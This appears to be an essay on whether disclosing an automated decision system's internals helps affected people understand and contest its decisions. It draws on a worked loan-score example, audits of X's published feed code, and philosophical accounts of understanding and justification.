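# Seeing inside a model, understanding it, and controlling its decisions

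## The assumption that seeing leads to understanding and understanding to control

Banks, employers, tax offices and immigration authorities now leave many decisions about individual people to computer systems. In these automated decisions, a program scores a loan application, ranks a job candidate, picks a taxpayer for an audit or sorts a visa file, and the organisation acts on the output, sometimes without a member of staff looking at it first. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, and the decision maker is the organisation that runs the system and acts on its output. Most decision subjects are laypeople, meaning that they have no training in statistics, programming or the field where the decision falls, even if they are experts in another field, like a surgeon applying for a mortgage.

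People subject to a system's decisions often learn the outcome and little else. A common remedy is to make the system visible by publishing its code, listing its data and stating its reasons. This assumes that people who can see how a system works will understand why it decided as it did, and that this understanding will let them do something about the decision.

Seeing, understanding and control can each mean several things. Here, seeing means having access to the inside of a system or to facts about it, and disclosure means giving that access, whether or not anyone can make sense of what is disclosed. Understanding means grasping why a decision came out as it did well enough to reason correctly about new cases, so someone who can only repeat the stated reason does not yet understand the decision. Control is the power to bring a decision, or the rule behind it, into line with one's own aims.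 Other people usually control the rule, but a decision subject may seek control over decisions about her through recourse, which means changing her own situation so that a later decision is favourable, or through contestation, which means challenging a decision already made as wrong and asking for its reversal.

### Who holds the assumption

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford gave the best-known description of this assumption in *Seeing without knowing*, an article in *New Media & Society*. They observed that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and that this habit recurs in recent writing on computing. They doubted both that seeing leads to understanding and that understanding leads to control, and they described ten limits of using transparency to hold systems accountable.

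In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argued against what they called the dominant position in the legal literature, that transparency would solve the problems of automated decisions. More recent writers tend to defend a weaker claim. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) define transparency as people's ability to see a system's design logic, data sources and operation. They also require explainability, which means that people can follow the reasoning behind a decision. Control depends on explainability, they argue, because only people who understand how a system reaches its decisions can intervene effectively. For example, a judge whose sentencing software recommends a heavy sentence cannot tell whether the recommendation is sound unless she knows whether it rests on the circumstances of the crime, earlier convictions or something else.

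This claim makes understanding a requirement for control but leaves open whether it is enough. Liu and Xu evidently think it is not, because they also ask for working means of intervention, such as a way for a physician to overrule a diagnostic tool and have the correction take effect, or an emergency stop on a surgical robot.

Another of their examples is less convincing. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that disadvantaged women, which Liu and Xu take as proof that people cannot control AI without transparency. But according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), a law article that defends disclosure, Amazon discovered the bias by testing the tool. The company had access, expertise and the power to switch the tool off. A job applicant would have had none of these, and the case does not show whether access alone would have helped her.

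In *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights*, Barocas, Bradley and colleagues (2017) focus more on the person a decision is about. She may not want a record of her visits to gay rights websites to count in decisions about her. They wrote that transparency about the particular decision "seems to be a prerequisite" for giving citizens that sort of control. Again, they claim that control needs transparency, which leaves open that it needs much else too.

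### An older ideal

The hope behind the assumption is much older than computers. *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society* (2020), a chapter on social media companies, traces the modern ideal of transparency to Enlightenment writers on government. Rousseau wanted public servants to be visible so that they would find it harder to defraud the state, and Jeremy Bentham held that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Sweden had already passed a law in 1766 giving its citizens the right to see certain government documents.

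The most famous slogan for this assumption comes from Louis Brandeis, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote that "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". In *Transparency's Ideological Drift*, Pozen traces the line to a December 1913 article in *Harper's Weekly*. Brandeis was writing about bankers. Investors at the time could judge a security no better than grocery shoppers could judge the ingredients of packaged food, and Brandeis thought the government should make companies disclose this information. Federal statutes followed, including the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. Legislatures in more than ninety countries later copied that act's main premise.

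Two mechanisms run through this history, and only one of them needs the public to understand anything. Bentham's official behaves better because he knows that somebody may be looking. Brandeis's investor does better because she reads what the company discloses and acts on it. The assumption about automated decisions takes after Brandeis, since it puts the work on the person who looks. (A model does not improve under observation, though the people who build and run it may.)

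The political ideal of transparency has a mixed record. The chapter cites Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, who reviewed twenty-five years of research and found the effects of transparency "much less pronounced than conventional wisdom suggests". According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), the law professor Mark Fenster went further in a 2017 book, arguing that a fully visible state under rational public control has never existed and is not a realistic aim.

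### The parts of a model and the kinds of explanation

A model here is a rule that turns recorded facts about a person into an output, such as a score or a yes or no. Each fact that the model takes as input, such as income or the number of missed payments, is a feature. A weight is a number that sets how much something counts and in which direction, and a threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. A person may choose these numbers, or a machine-learning program may calculate them from past cases, such as records of whether earlier customers repaid their loans. A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, can have billions of weights. Most of them apply to activations, which are intermediate quantities that the network computes between input and output. Activations need not correspond to any fact that a person would recognise. Code, features, weights, thresholds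 and activations are all model internals.

People call a model a black box for two reasons. Its owner may keep the internals secret, or the internals may be visible but too complicated to follow. Cofone and Strandburg focus on secrecy, which owners defend by citing trade secrets or the risk that applicants will game the system. They think writers often overstate the technical obstacle, since an owner can disclose a good deal even about a model that nobody can follow in detail.

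Models at the other end are simple enough to follow directly. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), which discusses software that flags students at risk, calls a model simulatable if a user can trace by hand how each input affects the result, and decomposable to the extent that each of its components is easy to explain. More generally, simulating a model means correctly predicting its output for a new case.

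For models that nobody can trace by hand, developers often supply explanations after the fact. These leave the model as it is and offer information about it that people may find easier to grasp. There are several sorts:

- Feature weights tell the reader how much each feature pushed a particular decision up or down.
- A local approximation is a simple model that imitates the complicated one only for cases close to the one in question. LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of the case and fits a simple formula to the outputs.
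- A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to come out otherwise.

Barocas and colleagues found explaining single decisions attractive because it may be easier than explaining the whole model and it answers the question a refused applicant asks. They also noted that a counterfactual can identify either the smallest set of facts whose removal would reverse the decision or the changes that would be easiest for the applicant to make. They judged the second much harder to work out, because it depends on cause and effect in the applicant's life and on how hard each change would be, as well as on the model.

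### A loan score

An imaginary lender gives 2 points for every 1,000 euros of yearly income, takes away 3 points for every 1,000 euros of debt and adds 10 points for each year at the current address. Applicants need 100 points. With income and debt in thousands of euros,

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 10 × years at address.

One applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 10,000 and has lived at her address for 2 years. Her score is 80 − 30 + 20 = 70, which is 30 points below the lender's threshold, so the lender refuses her.

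| Feature | Her value | Points | Change that would close the gap by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 40,000 euros | +80 | 15,000 euros more |
| Debt | 10,000 euros | −30 | 10,000 euros less |
| Years at current address | 2 | +20 | 3 more years |

She could also combine changes. An extra 6,000 euros of income and 6,000 euros less debt would bring 12 + 18 = 30 points.

This model is about as easy to follow as a model can be, because anyone can simulate it with a pencil. For example, an applicant with an income of 50,000 euros, a debt of 5,000 and 1 year at her address scores 100 − 15 + 10 = 95, and the lender refuses her too. The points column is an explanation by feature weights, and each entry in the last column is a counterfactual explanation. A local approximation would add nothing, because it would be no simpler than the formula.

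Even so, the formula doesn't show the applicant why a year at the same address earns as many points as 5,000 euros of income. Barocas and colleagues distinguish the reasons a model reached a decision from what they call deeper reasons. In their example, a model refuses someone credit because she has been in her job for only two months and shops where defaulters shop. She can know this and still ask why those facts count as evidence that she will default, whether a lender should use them, and whether the model passes on some earlier unfairness.

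### Insufficient, unnecessary or useless

Critics of the assumption may mean any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength and are easy to confuse. The first is that seeing is not sufficient for understanding, or understanding for control. The second is that the earlier step is not necessary, so people can understand without seeing, or control without understanding. The third is that disclosure and explanation are useless.

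The main thesis is that seeing a model does not guarantee understanding it, and that understanding it is not enough to control its decisions. The loan applicant, for example, knows the rule completely, but she still cannot find 15,000 euros of extra income or make three years pass by the end of the month. She also cannot make the lender give less weight to debt. People more often see a model without understanding it when the model is larger, but this can happen here too, if the applicant does not read formulas.

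*Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), on AI systems at work, says that seeing something, in the sense of being aware of it, does not automatically give the kind of knowledge that enables action. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), on the software that Canada uses to sort visa applications, warns that disclosure "does not straightforwardly translate into understanding", and that what governments publish often suits auditors and technical experts better than the people affected. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) borrow a distinction from David Heald's work on transparency in public organisations. Transparency is nominal when an organisation releases information, and effective only when there are people able to process and use it. Their complaint about most AI explanations covers both the step to understanding and the step to control, since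 the explanations are hard for lay users and have no connection to any possibility of change.

A different sort of case shows that a step can be unnecessary. Suppose a debt adviser tells the applicant to pay off what she owes before she tries again. She does, reaches 100 points and gets the loan without ever having heard of the formula. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) makes the related point that we rely on judges and committees without any deeper knowledge of how their brains work. The comparison is suggestive but limited, since courts commonly give reasons and a losing party can often appeal. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, because designers can build systems that prove to outsiders that they applied the same announced rules in every case, while parts of them stay secret. An applicant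 could have this evidence of consistent treatment and still not know why the lender refused her.

Liu and Xu claim that control requires understanding. Only cases of control without understanding count against this claim, so it cannot be refuted by showing that people understood a decision and could not change it.

Disclosure can be useful even when it is insufficient. Suppose that the applicant's debt of 10,000 euros is an old loan that she has already repaid. Her correct score is 80 + 20 = 100, exactly enough. She is unlikely to discover the mistake unless someone shows her the figure the lender used. Cofone and Strandburg consider it a social benefit, not gaming, when people use information about a system to become eligible or to avoid an unjustified refusal. They also want disclosure for the sake of the wider public. Under their proposal, if error rates differed sharply between groups,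 there would be a presumption that the decision maker must disclose more.

Disclosure can also help laypeople who don't understand it, if someone else does. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that critics of public algorithm registers, including the Rotterdam Court of Auditors, would rather aim them at oversight authorities and watchdogs than at citizens. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose, calls transparency a prerequisite for public accountability but "far from sufficient on its own". It adds that disclosure might do harm if a company uses it to create an illusion of progress and avoid closer scrutiny.

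The claims therefore need different evidence. A few clear cases are enough to show that one step does not guarantee the next. Showing that disclosure or explanation is useless would require comparing people who received it with similar people who did not, and finding that the recipients did no better.

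## What can be seen when a system is opened

A lender that agrees to open its system still has to choose what to publish. It can release the source code, the list of features, the weights, the past cases a program used to calculate those weights, or the reasons for one refusal. If the model is a neural network, the lender can also release the activations. Each of these provides different information, and a refused applicant would want only some of it.

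### What each kind of disclosure answers

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers carry out. It sets out the steps of a calculation, but the numbers that go into those steps often sit in a separate file. Suppose the imaginary lender publishes its code and nothing else. The applicant reads

score = a × income + b × debt + c × years at address

followed by an instruction to refuse anyone whose score is below t. She learns that the lender adds three things up and compares the total with a cut-off. But she doesn't know a, b, c or t, so she can't calculate her score, and she can't even be sure that debt counts against her.

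A feature list shows a loan applicant what information the lender uses. She may object to the list itself, for example because she thinks a lender shouldn't ask how long she has lived somewhere. But the list doesn't show how much each feature counts, which may be almost nothing. It can also falsely reassure her. Even if sex isn't on the list, the model may still treat women differently, because another feature, such as years of part-time work, can stand in for it.

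When a model is small, its weights give the applicant the complete rule, and she can do the whole calculation herself. With a neural network, reading a billion weights at one per second, day and night, would take her almost 32 years. She would still understand little about the model, because each weight has its effect only in combination with the others.

The training data are the past cases used to set the weights. A reader can look for gaps in them and may find, for instance, that hardly any of the earlier borrowers were under 25. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers data much more important than code in software that recommends content. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, he writes that two models usually behave more alike if they learn from the same data by different methods than if they learn from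 different data by the same method. But a reader can't tell from the data alone which patterns the program picked up, and a lender usually can't publish the data because they are other people's records.

The reasons for one decision come closest to what the applicant wants to know, but they leave out how the system treats everybody else. Kroll (2018) raises this objection to an individual right to explanation in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*. One of his examples is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely an arrested person is to offend again. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. No arrestee could have discovered this from an explanation of their own score.

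Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) argue in *The Case Against Explainability* that reasons achieve less for AI decisions than they do in law. A judge who knows that she will have to justify a sentence may think harder about it, so the duty to give reasons can improve the decision, but attaching an explanation to a credit score does not improve the score. In law, they argue, reasons also help people defend their rights, show respect for people's capacity to judge for themselves, and strengthen the decision maker's authority. They think explanations of AI decisions serve only the last of these functions well, which they consider dangerous because it leaves people open to manipulation. This seems too pessimistic about errors of fact. An applicant refused over a loan that she has already repaid gains a lot from learning that the debt was the reason, even if software generated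 the explanation.

Activations are the most detailed record of a single case. To a layperson they are a very long list of unlabelled numbers. Specialists can search them for patterns and try to change what the network does, but an applicant could not find answers to their own questions in a printout alone. Activations also disappear quickly unless somebody saves them. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, cite Nicholas Diakopoulos's point that a program could compute and briefly hold in memory a value that corresponds to a person's race, and that a freedom of information request could not compel its disclosure.

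### The code behind X's feed

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that selects posts for its users' "For You" feed. Its owner, Elon Musk, announced that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Outsiders can check his claim by trying to simulate the system.

The program first gathers well over a thousand candidate posts. For each one, machine-learning models predict how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

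score = weight of a like × probability of a like + weight of a reply × probability of a reply + …

Twitter's formula gives each post a score, and posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Narayanan thought the formula was the most important part of the release, and noted that no major platform had published one before. But the formula's weights weren't in the code. Twitter changed them often, kept them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

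Outside readers learned from the formula that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). If a like has a weight of 1, and a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, the like adds 0.10 to the post's score and the reply adds 0.27. Most of the score then comes from the small chance of a reply. Negative feedback also had a high weight, so Narayanan concluded that users could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

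Twitter's code could also settle some factual disputes. After reports that Twitter was pushing down posts about Ukraine, Solomon Messing read the code and found that the reports were wrong. But he wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, that people can't learn much without the features, parameters and data, which combine into a system that is effectively different for everyone.

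A user could not find out why she had seen a particular post. The formula needs the probabilities that the models predicted for her and that post, and Twitter released neither the trained models nor the data, whose release would have violated users' privacy. Musk's promise failed in 2023 because nobody outside the company could run the program as it ran for a real user.

X published a large update to the code in September 2025, bringing it to about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through the code until they found what produced it or reached something X had not released. They sorted the components into four classes.

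| What X published | What a reader can work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and its numbers | What the component does | A rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| The logic without the numbers in actual use | What it does, but not how strongly | The 30 ranking weights |
| Only a request to an outside service | That something makes a judgement, and what sort of signal comes back | The models that predict likes and replies |
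| Only a name | Almost nothing | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes towards the feed |

They found 13 dead ends, their term for places where working code depends on something missing from the release. Most of what determines what happens to a post fell outside the fully readable class. For example, all 30 ranking weights default to 0.0 in the code, which would give every post a score of zero. Another published default multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a reply from an author the user doesn't follow keeps 0.5625 of its original score. A reader can't tell from the release whether X uses those values.

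The release could also mislead a careful reader, because X had left in parts of its 2023 code that nothing in the new feed used. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references in that old code to settings that the release no longer defines. If they had not checked which code was still in use, they would have reported gaps in mechanisms that the published feed no longer used.

Later releases have filled some of the gaps. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X published a new version of the code in January 2026, and that Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks with notes on what had changed. Musk's AI company, xAI, hosts this code, and its *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes a May update that added a version programmers can run from beginning to end. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X published ranking weights in August and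 cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Bekavac and Mayer's count of dead ends therefore applies only to the older code, which X's help pages still cited at the time of their audit. The weights make it clearer what X rewards, but a user who asks why she saw a post also needs the live system's predictions about her, which depend on her own history.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to read them, and machine learning at a useful scale produces calculations that don't match the way even skilled people reason. Disclosure directly reduces only secrecy, and X's releases show that it may remove only part of it.

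Many people still lack the skill to read a system's code after it is published. X wrote its code mostly in the programming languages Scala and Java, which few of its users can read. Even Bekavac and Mayer used AI models to trace references across the files before checking the results themselves. But people can benefit from someone else's skill, as Twitter users could from Messing's finding about Ukraine, although they had to trust him. So disclosure can indirectly reduce this source of opacity if someone competent takes an interest and the question is a general one, since an expert is much less likely to spend a week on why one user saw one post.

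The mismatch of scale is harder to overcome because it affects experts too. X's paid blue checkmark illustrates this. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying authors by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for users who didn't. Narayanan warned that this didn't mean two to four times as many readers, since reach depends on how users respond. Still, a programmer could find the rule in the code. In the 2025 code, these multipliers are gone or are in parts that no longer run. The ranking model now receives the author's checkmark as one feature among many, and it may raise or lower the score by an amount that nobody can read in the code. If the model were published, experts could test it with and without the checkmark, but they would learn the checkmark's effect only on the posts they tried.

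The 2025 update also lets Grok, a large language model, label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The code contains filters that X can switch on to remove posts with some of these labels. It doesn't define spam, because Grok makes that judgement internally. Bekavac and Mayer add that publishing Grok's instructions and weights wouldn't fully solve this, since the model might label the same post differently on a second run.

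### Ananny and Crawford's limits

Five of the ten limits in *Seeing without knowing* concern comprehension. (The others concern power, the harm that openness can do, trust, false choices between total secrecy and total openness, and professionals who guard their expertise.)

An organisation can hide important facts by releasing so much material that readers miss them. Ananny and Crawford take from Cynthia Stohl and colleagues a distinction between doing this by accident and doing it on purpose. They give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records with hundreds of reams of printed paper. The unused code in X's release had a similar effect on readers, whatever X intended.

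Seeing a system is also different from learning how it behaves. Ananny and Crawford draw on education research in which children learn about complex systems by building them, changing parts and watching what happens. Some of the construction kits deliberately hide some processes so that others stand out. By this reasoning, a form that let the loan applicant try different incomes and debts might teach her more than the formula would, even though it would show her less of the system's inner workings.

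Their technical limit is close to Burrell's point about scale, and they support it with a case that didn't involve secrecy. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled Black people as "gorillas", and even the engineers who had built the system and had complete access to it couldn't say exactly where the fault arose. Researchers have since developed better tools for looking inside neural networks.

Another difficulty is that whatever an organisation publishes describes its system at one moment, and the system may change soon afterwards. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update its recommendation algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. The repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received two substantial updates over the next two and a half years.

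Finally, disclosure leaves individuals to look for the information, interpret it, judge its importance and often compare it with information about other systems. A mortgage applicant with three offers would have to do this for three lenders, which may not publish the same things. This assumes a perfectly informed chooser, whom Ananny and Crawford call a "persistent fiction". They think access to code may be necessary for holding a system to account, but they object that people stop there.

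### Fidelity

When nobody can read a model, one response is to publish a simpler account of it. Fidelity is the degree to which this account matches what the model does, and it is often measured as the share of cases in which the two give the same output. If a simple formula agrees with a lender's model on 960 of 1,000 applicants, its fidelity is 96 per cent, and the other 40 applicants receive an account that gets their decisions wrong. Fidelity is different from accuracy, because an account can perfectly match a model that is bad at predicting who will repay.

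Suppose the imaginary lender's real model follows the formula from the loan example, except that it stops counting years at the same address after the fourth. The applicant has lived at hers for 2 years and has 70 points. In a local approximation, each extra year is worth 10 points, which is correct for cases close to hers. She needs 30 more points, so she waits three years. Her score is then 80 − 30 + 40 = 90, and the lender refuses her again. The approximation was simple partly because it left out the cap, which she needed to know about to plan.

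In this case, the lender could correct the explanation by adding "up to four years". A neural network may contain many such exceptions, which also depend on one another. Each exception the lender adds makes the explanation more faithful to the model but harder to read, and a complete explanation would reproduce the whole model.

High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the account names the right features. If a lender's model relies on postcodes, and people with high incomes mostly live in certain postcodes, an account that mentions only income may agree with the model nearly every time. But it would wrongly imply that an applicant could improve her chances by getting a pay rise without moving.

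Kroll worries that explanations can become "just-so" stories that make a mistaken idea look credible. A system's wrong outputs come with explanations too, and people are inclined to believe a machine. Every explanation leaves something out, including the ones people give each other, so simplification is not a fault in itself. If a lender published all its model's weights, the explanation would be perfectly faithful but would not help most applicants. An omission matters if it would change what the reader concludes about her own case, which she usually cannot check.

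### Kroll's reply

In the same article, Kroll mainly argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody built it for a purpose, chose one design over others and decided that it worked well enough to use, and those decisions can be understood even if the machinery can't. He thinks people who call a system a black box focus on the machinery instead, fail to follow it, and conclude that nobody can understand the system. If an organisation can't account for the decisions behind a system, Kroll calls that malpractice and objects to treating it as a fact of nature.

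He describes two approaches, neither of which depends on reading source code. The first examines the design: what the system is for, who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know that the result meets the requirements. The second examines behaviour by comparing the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happens to people afterwards, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

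His credit example shows the strength of this approach. A machine-learning program might well find that people in expensive clothes tend to repay their loans. A lender shouldn't rely on this pattern, because good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy and applicants could easily borrow a suit. People can see this problem without tracing the model's weights, and proper testing should lead the lender to reject the model. Kroll's questions also cover what Barocas and colleagues called deeper reasons, such as why a lender should count years at an address at all.

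This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can hold the makers of complex systems responsible, but it helps the layperson less. Suppose the lender gives the applicant its design file, and she reads that the model is meant to predict missed payments, that the lender tried two alternatives, and that the chosen version did best on 50,000 past loans. She can judge somewhat better whether the system is reasonable, but she still can't say why it refused her or what it would do with a slightly different applicant, so she doesn't yet understand the decision in the sense that matters here. The file may also be too technical for her. In fields where failures can kill, such as aviation, engineers write documents that argue for a system's safety, and Kroll describes the intended reader of these documents as a sceptical expert.

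Kroll concedes the further problem that people who need information about a system's design for review generally can't get it, even though it almost always exists. This fits his argument, which blames opacity on the power of the people who run systems. But if the lender won't explain its system, the applicant understands it no better than if nobody could.

Examining behaviour is more promising for the applicant, though not through audits, which need data on thousands of people. Kroll also includes reviewing what went into a single decision, so that somebody can correct errors. The applicant can do this without training, because she knows whether she has repaid the loan.

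## What counts as understanding an automated decision

An applicant who finds a repaid loan in her file can ask the lender to correct the file without understanding the decision, because she doesn't need to know how the lender would treat a slightly different applicant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports a common intuition that understanding takes more intellectual sophistication than closely related states. Philosophers disagree about what this added sophistication consists of, and their answers affect what a lender would have to give an applicant for her to understand a decision.

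### Being told why

An applicant who is refused a loan can have several things that resemble understanding. If the lender sends her its formula and she never opens the file, she has information. If she reads that her score was 70 and the cutoff was 100, she knows that she fell 30 points short. If she also reads that she would have got the loan without her debt, she knows why she was refused, at least in the everyday sense.

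Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that a person can know why something happens without understanding why. His example is a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. The man knows why the earth is warming, but he can't say how a huge volcanic eruption would affect temperatures, or what would happen if all human activity stopped. Páez takes this test from the philosopher James Woodward, who called these "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

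The loan applicant can fail the same test. Suppose she moves in with her sister to save rent and pays off all 10,000 euros of her debt. The letter was right that she would have reached 100 points without the debt. But the move reset her years at her address to zero, so she scores 80 and the lender refuses her again.

She may well have felt that she understood the letter. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, discuss the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they understand something better than they do. They note that people start to notice their ignorance when asked to explain it. An applicant who accepts "debt" as the reason might discover how little she knows when a friend asks whether moving house would matter. A lender therefore can't show that customers understand its letters by asking whether they found them clear.

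### Understanding as a set of abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. People who understand can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case that nobody has explained to them. The last ability is the hardest to fake, because memory doesn't help with new cases.

Suppose Ana has memorised the lender's weights of 2, −3 and 10 and its threshold of 100. Ben can calculate with them. Carla has never seen the weights, but she can explain that a lender considers debt because someone who already owes money has less left each month to repay a new loan.

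A neighbour earns 30,000 euros, owes nothing and has lived at her address for 5 years. When asked whether the neighbour will get a loan, Ana can only repeat the numbers. Sokol and Flach compare people like her to students who memorise a textbook and pass the exam but can't solve a related problem. Ben works out that the neighbour scores 60 + 50 = 110. He can also explain that she gets the loan, despite earning 10,000 euros less than the refused applicant, because she has no debt and has lived at her address longer.

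Ben seems to pass both Hills's test and Woodward's. Sokol and Flach would still hesitate to say that Ben understands, because they hold that a person can watch a process and replicate it without understanding it. They distinguish functional understanding, which is enough to use a thing, from structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. Knowing only that flipping a switch turns on a lamp is functional understanding, while knowing about closed circuits is structural and can be applied to other devices.

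This objection is too strong if the question is why the program refused the applicant. The formula is the whole mechanism, and Ben can say which parts of it made the difference between her and her neighbour. But he doesn't understand lending. He couldn't tell a sensible formula from an absurd one, and if the lender replaced debt with shoe size, he would go on calculating without objection. Carla understands lending and would object to shoe size at once, but she can't say whether the neighbour will get the loan, because that depends on the weights.

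Sullivan, in *Understanding*, agrees with Hills that understanding why involves certain abilities, but argues that they are the same kind that ordinary knowledge involves, not practical know-how. This makes little difference to the applicant, who faces the same what-if questions either way. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, an article in *Ethics*, makes an objection with more practical consequences. It describes Hills's abilities as too narrow a basis for moral understanding, partly because they leave out the importance of first-personal experience. Whether a lender should reward people for staying at one address is partly a moral question, and a tenant whose landlords keep selling the building may understand what is wrong with the rule better than Ben does, even if she can't do his calculations.

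### Accounts that are partly false

If a lender's model is too complicated to follow, the applicant can only get a simplified account, and some of it will be false. Many philosophers think that a false explanation gives no understanding of why something happened. Páez quotes Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who blames vandals for burning down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. The man doesn't understand why his house burned down.

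Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand why the bridge fell. One difference between the cases is that the engineer would then strengthen the right part of the bridge, while the man would buy better locks and leave the wiring alone.

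Catherine Elgin, whose work Páez draws on, calls such helpful inaccuracies "felicitous falsehoods". An underground map gets the distances between stations wrong, which makes it easier to read, but it has to get the lines, stations and interchanges right. Such a representation can be what Elgin calls "true enough". It may be approximately true, its errors may be irrelevant, or it may be wrong only in cases that don't matter to the user.

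Whether an account is true enough depends on what someone wants to do with it. The lender that stops counting years at an address after the fourth could give applicants a formula that leaves out this cap. The formula would be true enough for an applicant who means to pay off her debt this month, but badly misleading for one who plans to wait three years. The lender doesn't know which applicant is reading. Páez asks that a simplified account stay as faithful to the model as possible, state its limits and suit its intended reader. Stating the limits matters most here, because a reader who knows that the formula may fail beyond four years can at least ask about it.

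Páez also argues that people can't understand a single decision without some grasp of the model behind it. He doubts that trying different inputs provides this, because the resulting generalisations have only "a very weak inductive base". An applicant who raised her years from 2 to 3 and then to 4 on an online form would gain 10 points each time, and she would expect 10 more for the fifth. But she would have found the cap if she had tried the fifth year too, and Páez himself describes tinkering with a system as a way of beginning to understand it. Experimenting can answer what-if questions over the range she has tried, which may be all she needs.

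### How a decision was reached and why it is correct

Ben can explain how the program reached its decision, and Carla can say something about whether it was a good one. Philosophers of action draw a similar distinction for people between a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason, which is what counts in favour of the act.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. In its example, a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This fully explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

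They think that people subject to automated decisions need a justification and should have a right to one, and that a right to an explanation matters much less. They compare this to an American appeals court, which normally reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't speculate about what really moved her. In their view, explanation methods such as LIME provide neither an explanation nor a justification. These methods are supposed to show how the model decided, but they supply only a local approximation, which isn't a justification because an automatic procedure doesn't reliably track moral considerations.

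Two of their own points weaken the case against looking inside. They concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, so what moved the judge is sometimes relevant. To show that understanding a system needn't increase trust in it, they also imagine a clear and otherwise fair program for allocating donated organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car. They are right about trust, but people who read the program would have an excellent reason to lose it, and they might never have found that reason in a justification.

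### The argument for justification instead of transparency

Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu developed the case for justification further in 2026. They define transparency as the openness of a program's inner workings. They call a program justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct, and a decision is correct if it meets the standards that fit the situation. For a medical treatment, one such standard is that the likely result suits the patient's priorities.

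They imagine a pair of programs. One is a black box that makes recommendations. The other, trained on the subject matter and on moral philosophy, writes an argument for each recommendation, which needn't match how the black box arrived at it. A human being reads the argument and then accepts or rejects the recommendation. In outline, they reason as follows:

1. How a program reached a decision and what makes the decision correct are different questions.
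2. Programs seldom work with the facts that make a decision correct. They mostly use proxies, which are other facts that tend to go along with those.
3. Looking inside a program therefore reveals its proxies, but doesn't tell people whether the decision is correct or why.
4. People want transparency for the sake of fair procedure, planning, challenging decisions and trust. All of these aims depend on the standards that a decision should meet.
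5. Justifications therefore serve these aims at least as well, and a program that supplies them has no need to be transparent.

They support the claim about proxies with a case that Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019. A healthcare system used a program to allocate resources to patients, with expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The program predicted spending accurately, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients at the same level of spending, so it underestimated Black patients' need.

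Muralidharan and Savulescu point out that knowing how the program calculated spending would not have revealed this. It also would not have settled the right standard for allocating resources, which somebody had to decide. If resources should go to the sickest, the program made the wrong decisions about Black patients. If they should go to those who would benefit most, spending might conceivably have been a good proxy.

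The case shows that transparency isn't enough. It was still needed, because critics had to know that the program predicted spending before they could ask whether spending was a fair stand-in for need. If a second program had written a justification for each patient in terms of medical need, a patient low on the list would have read that others were sicker and might never have seen the word "spending".

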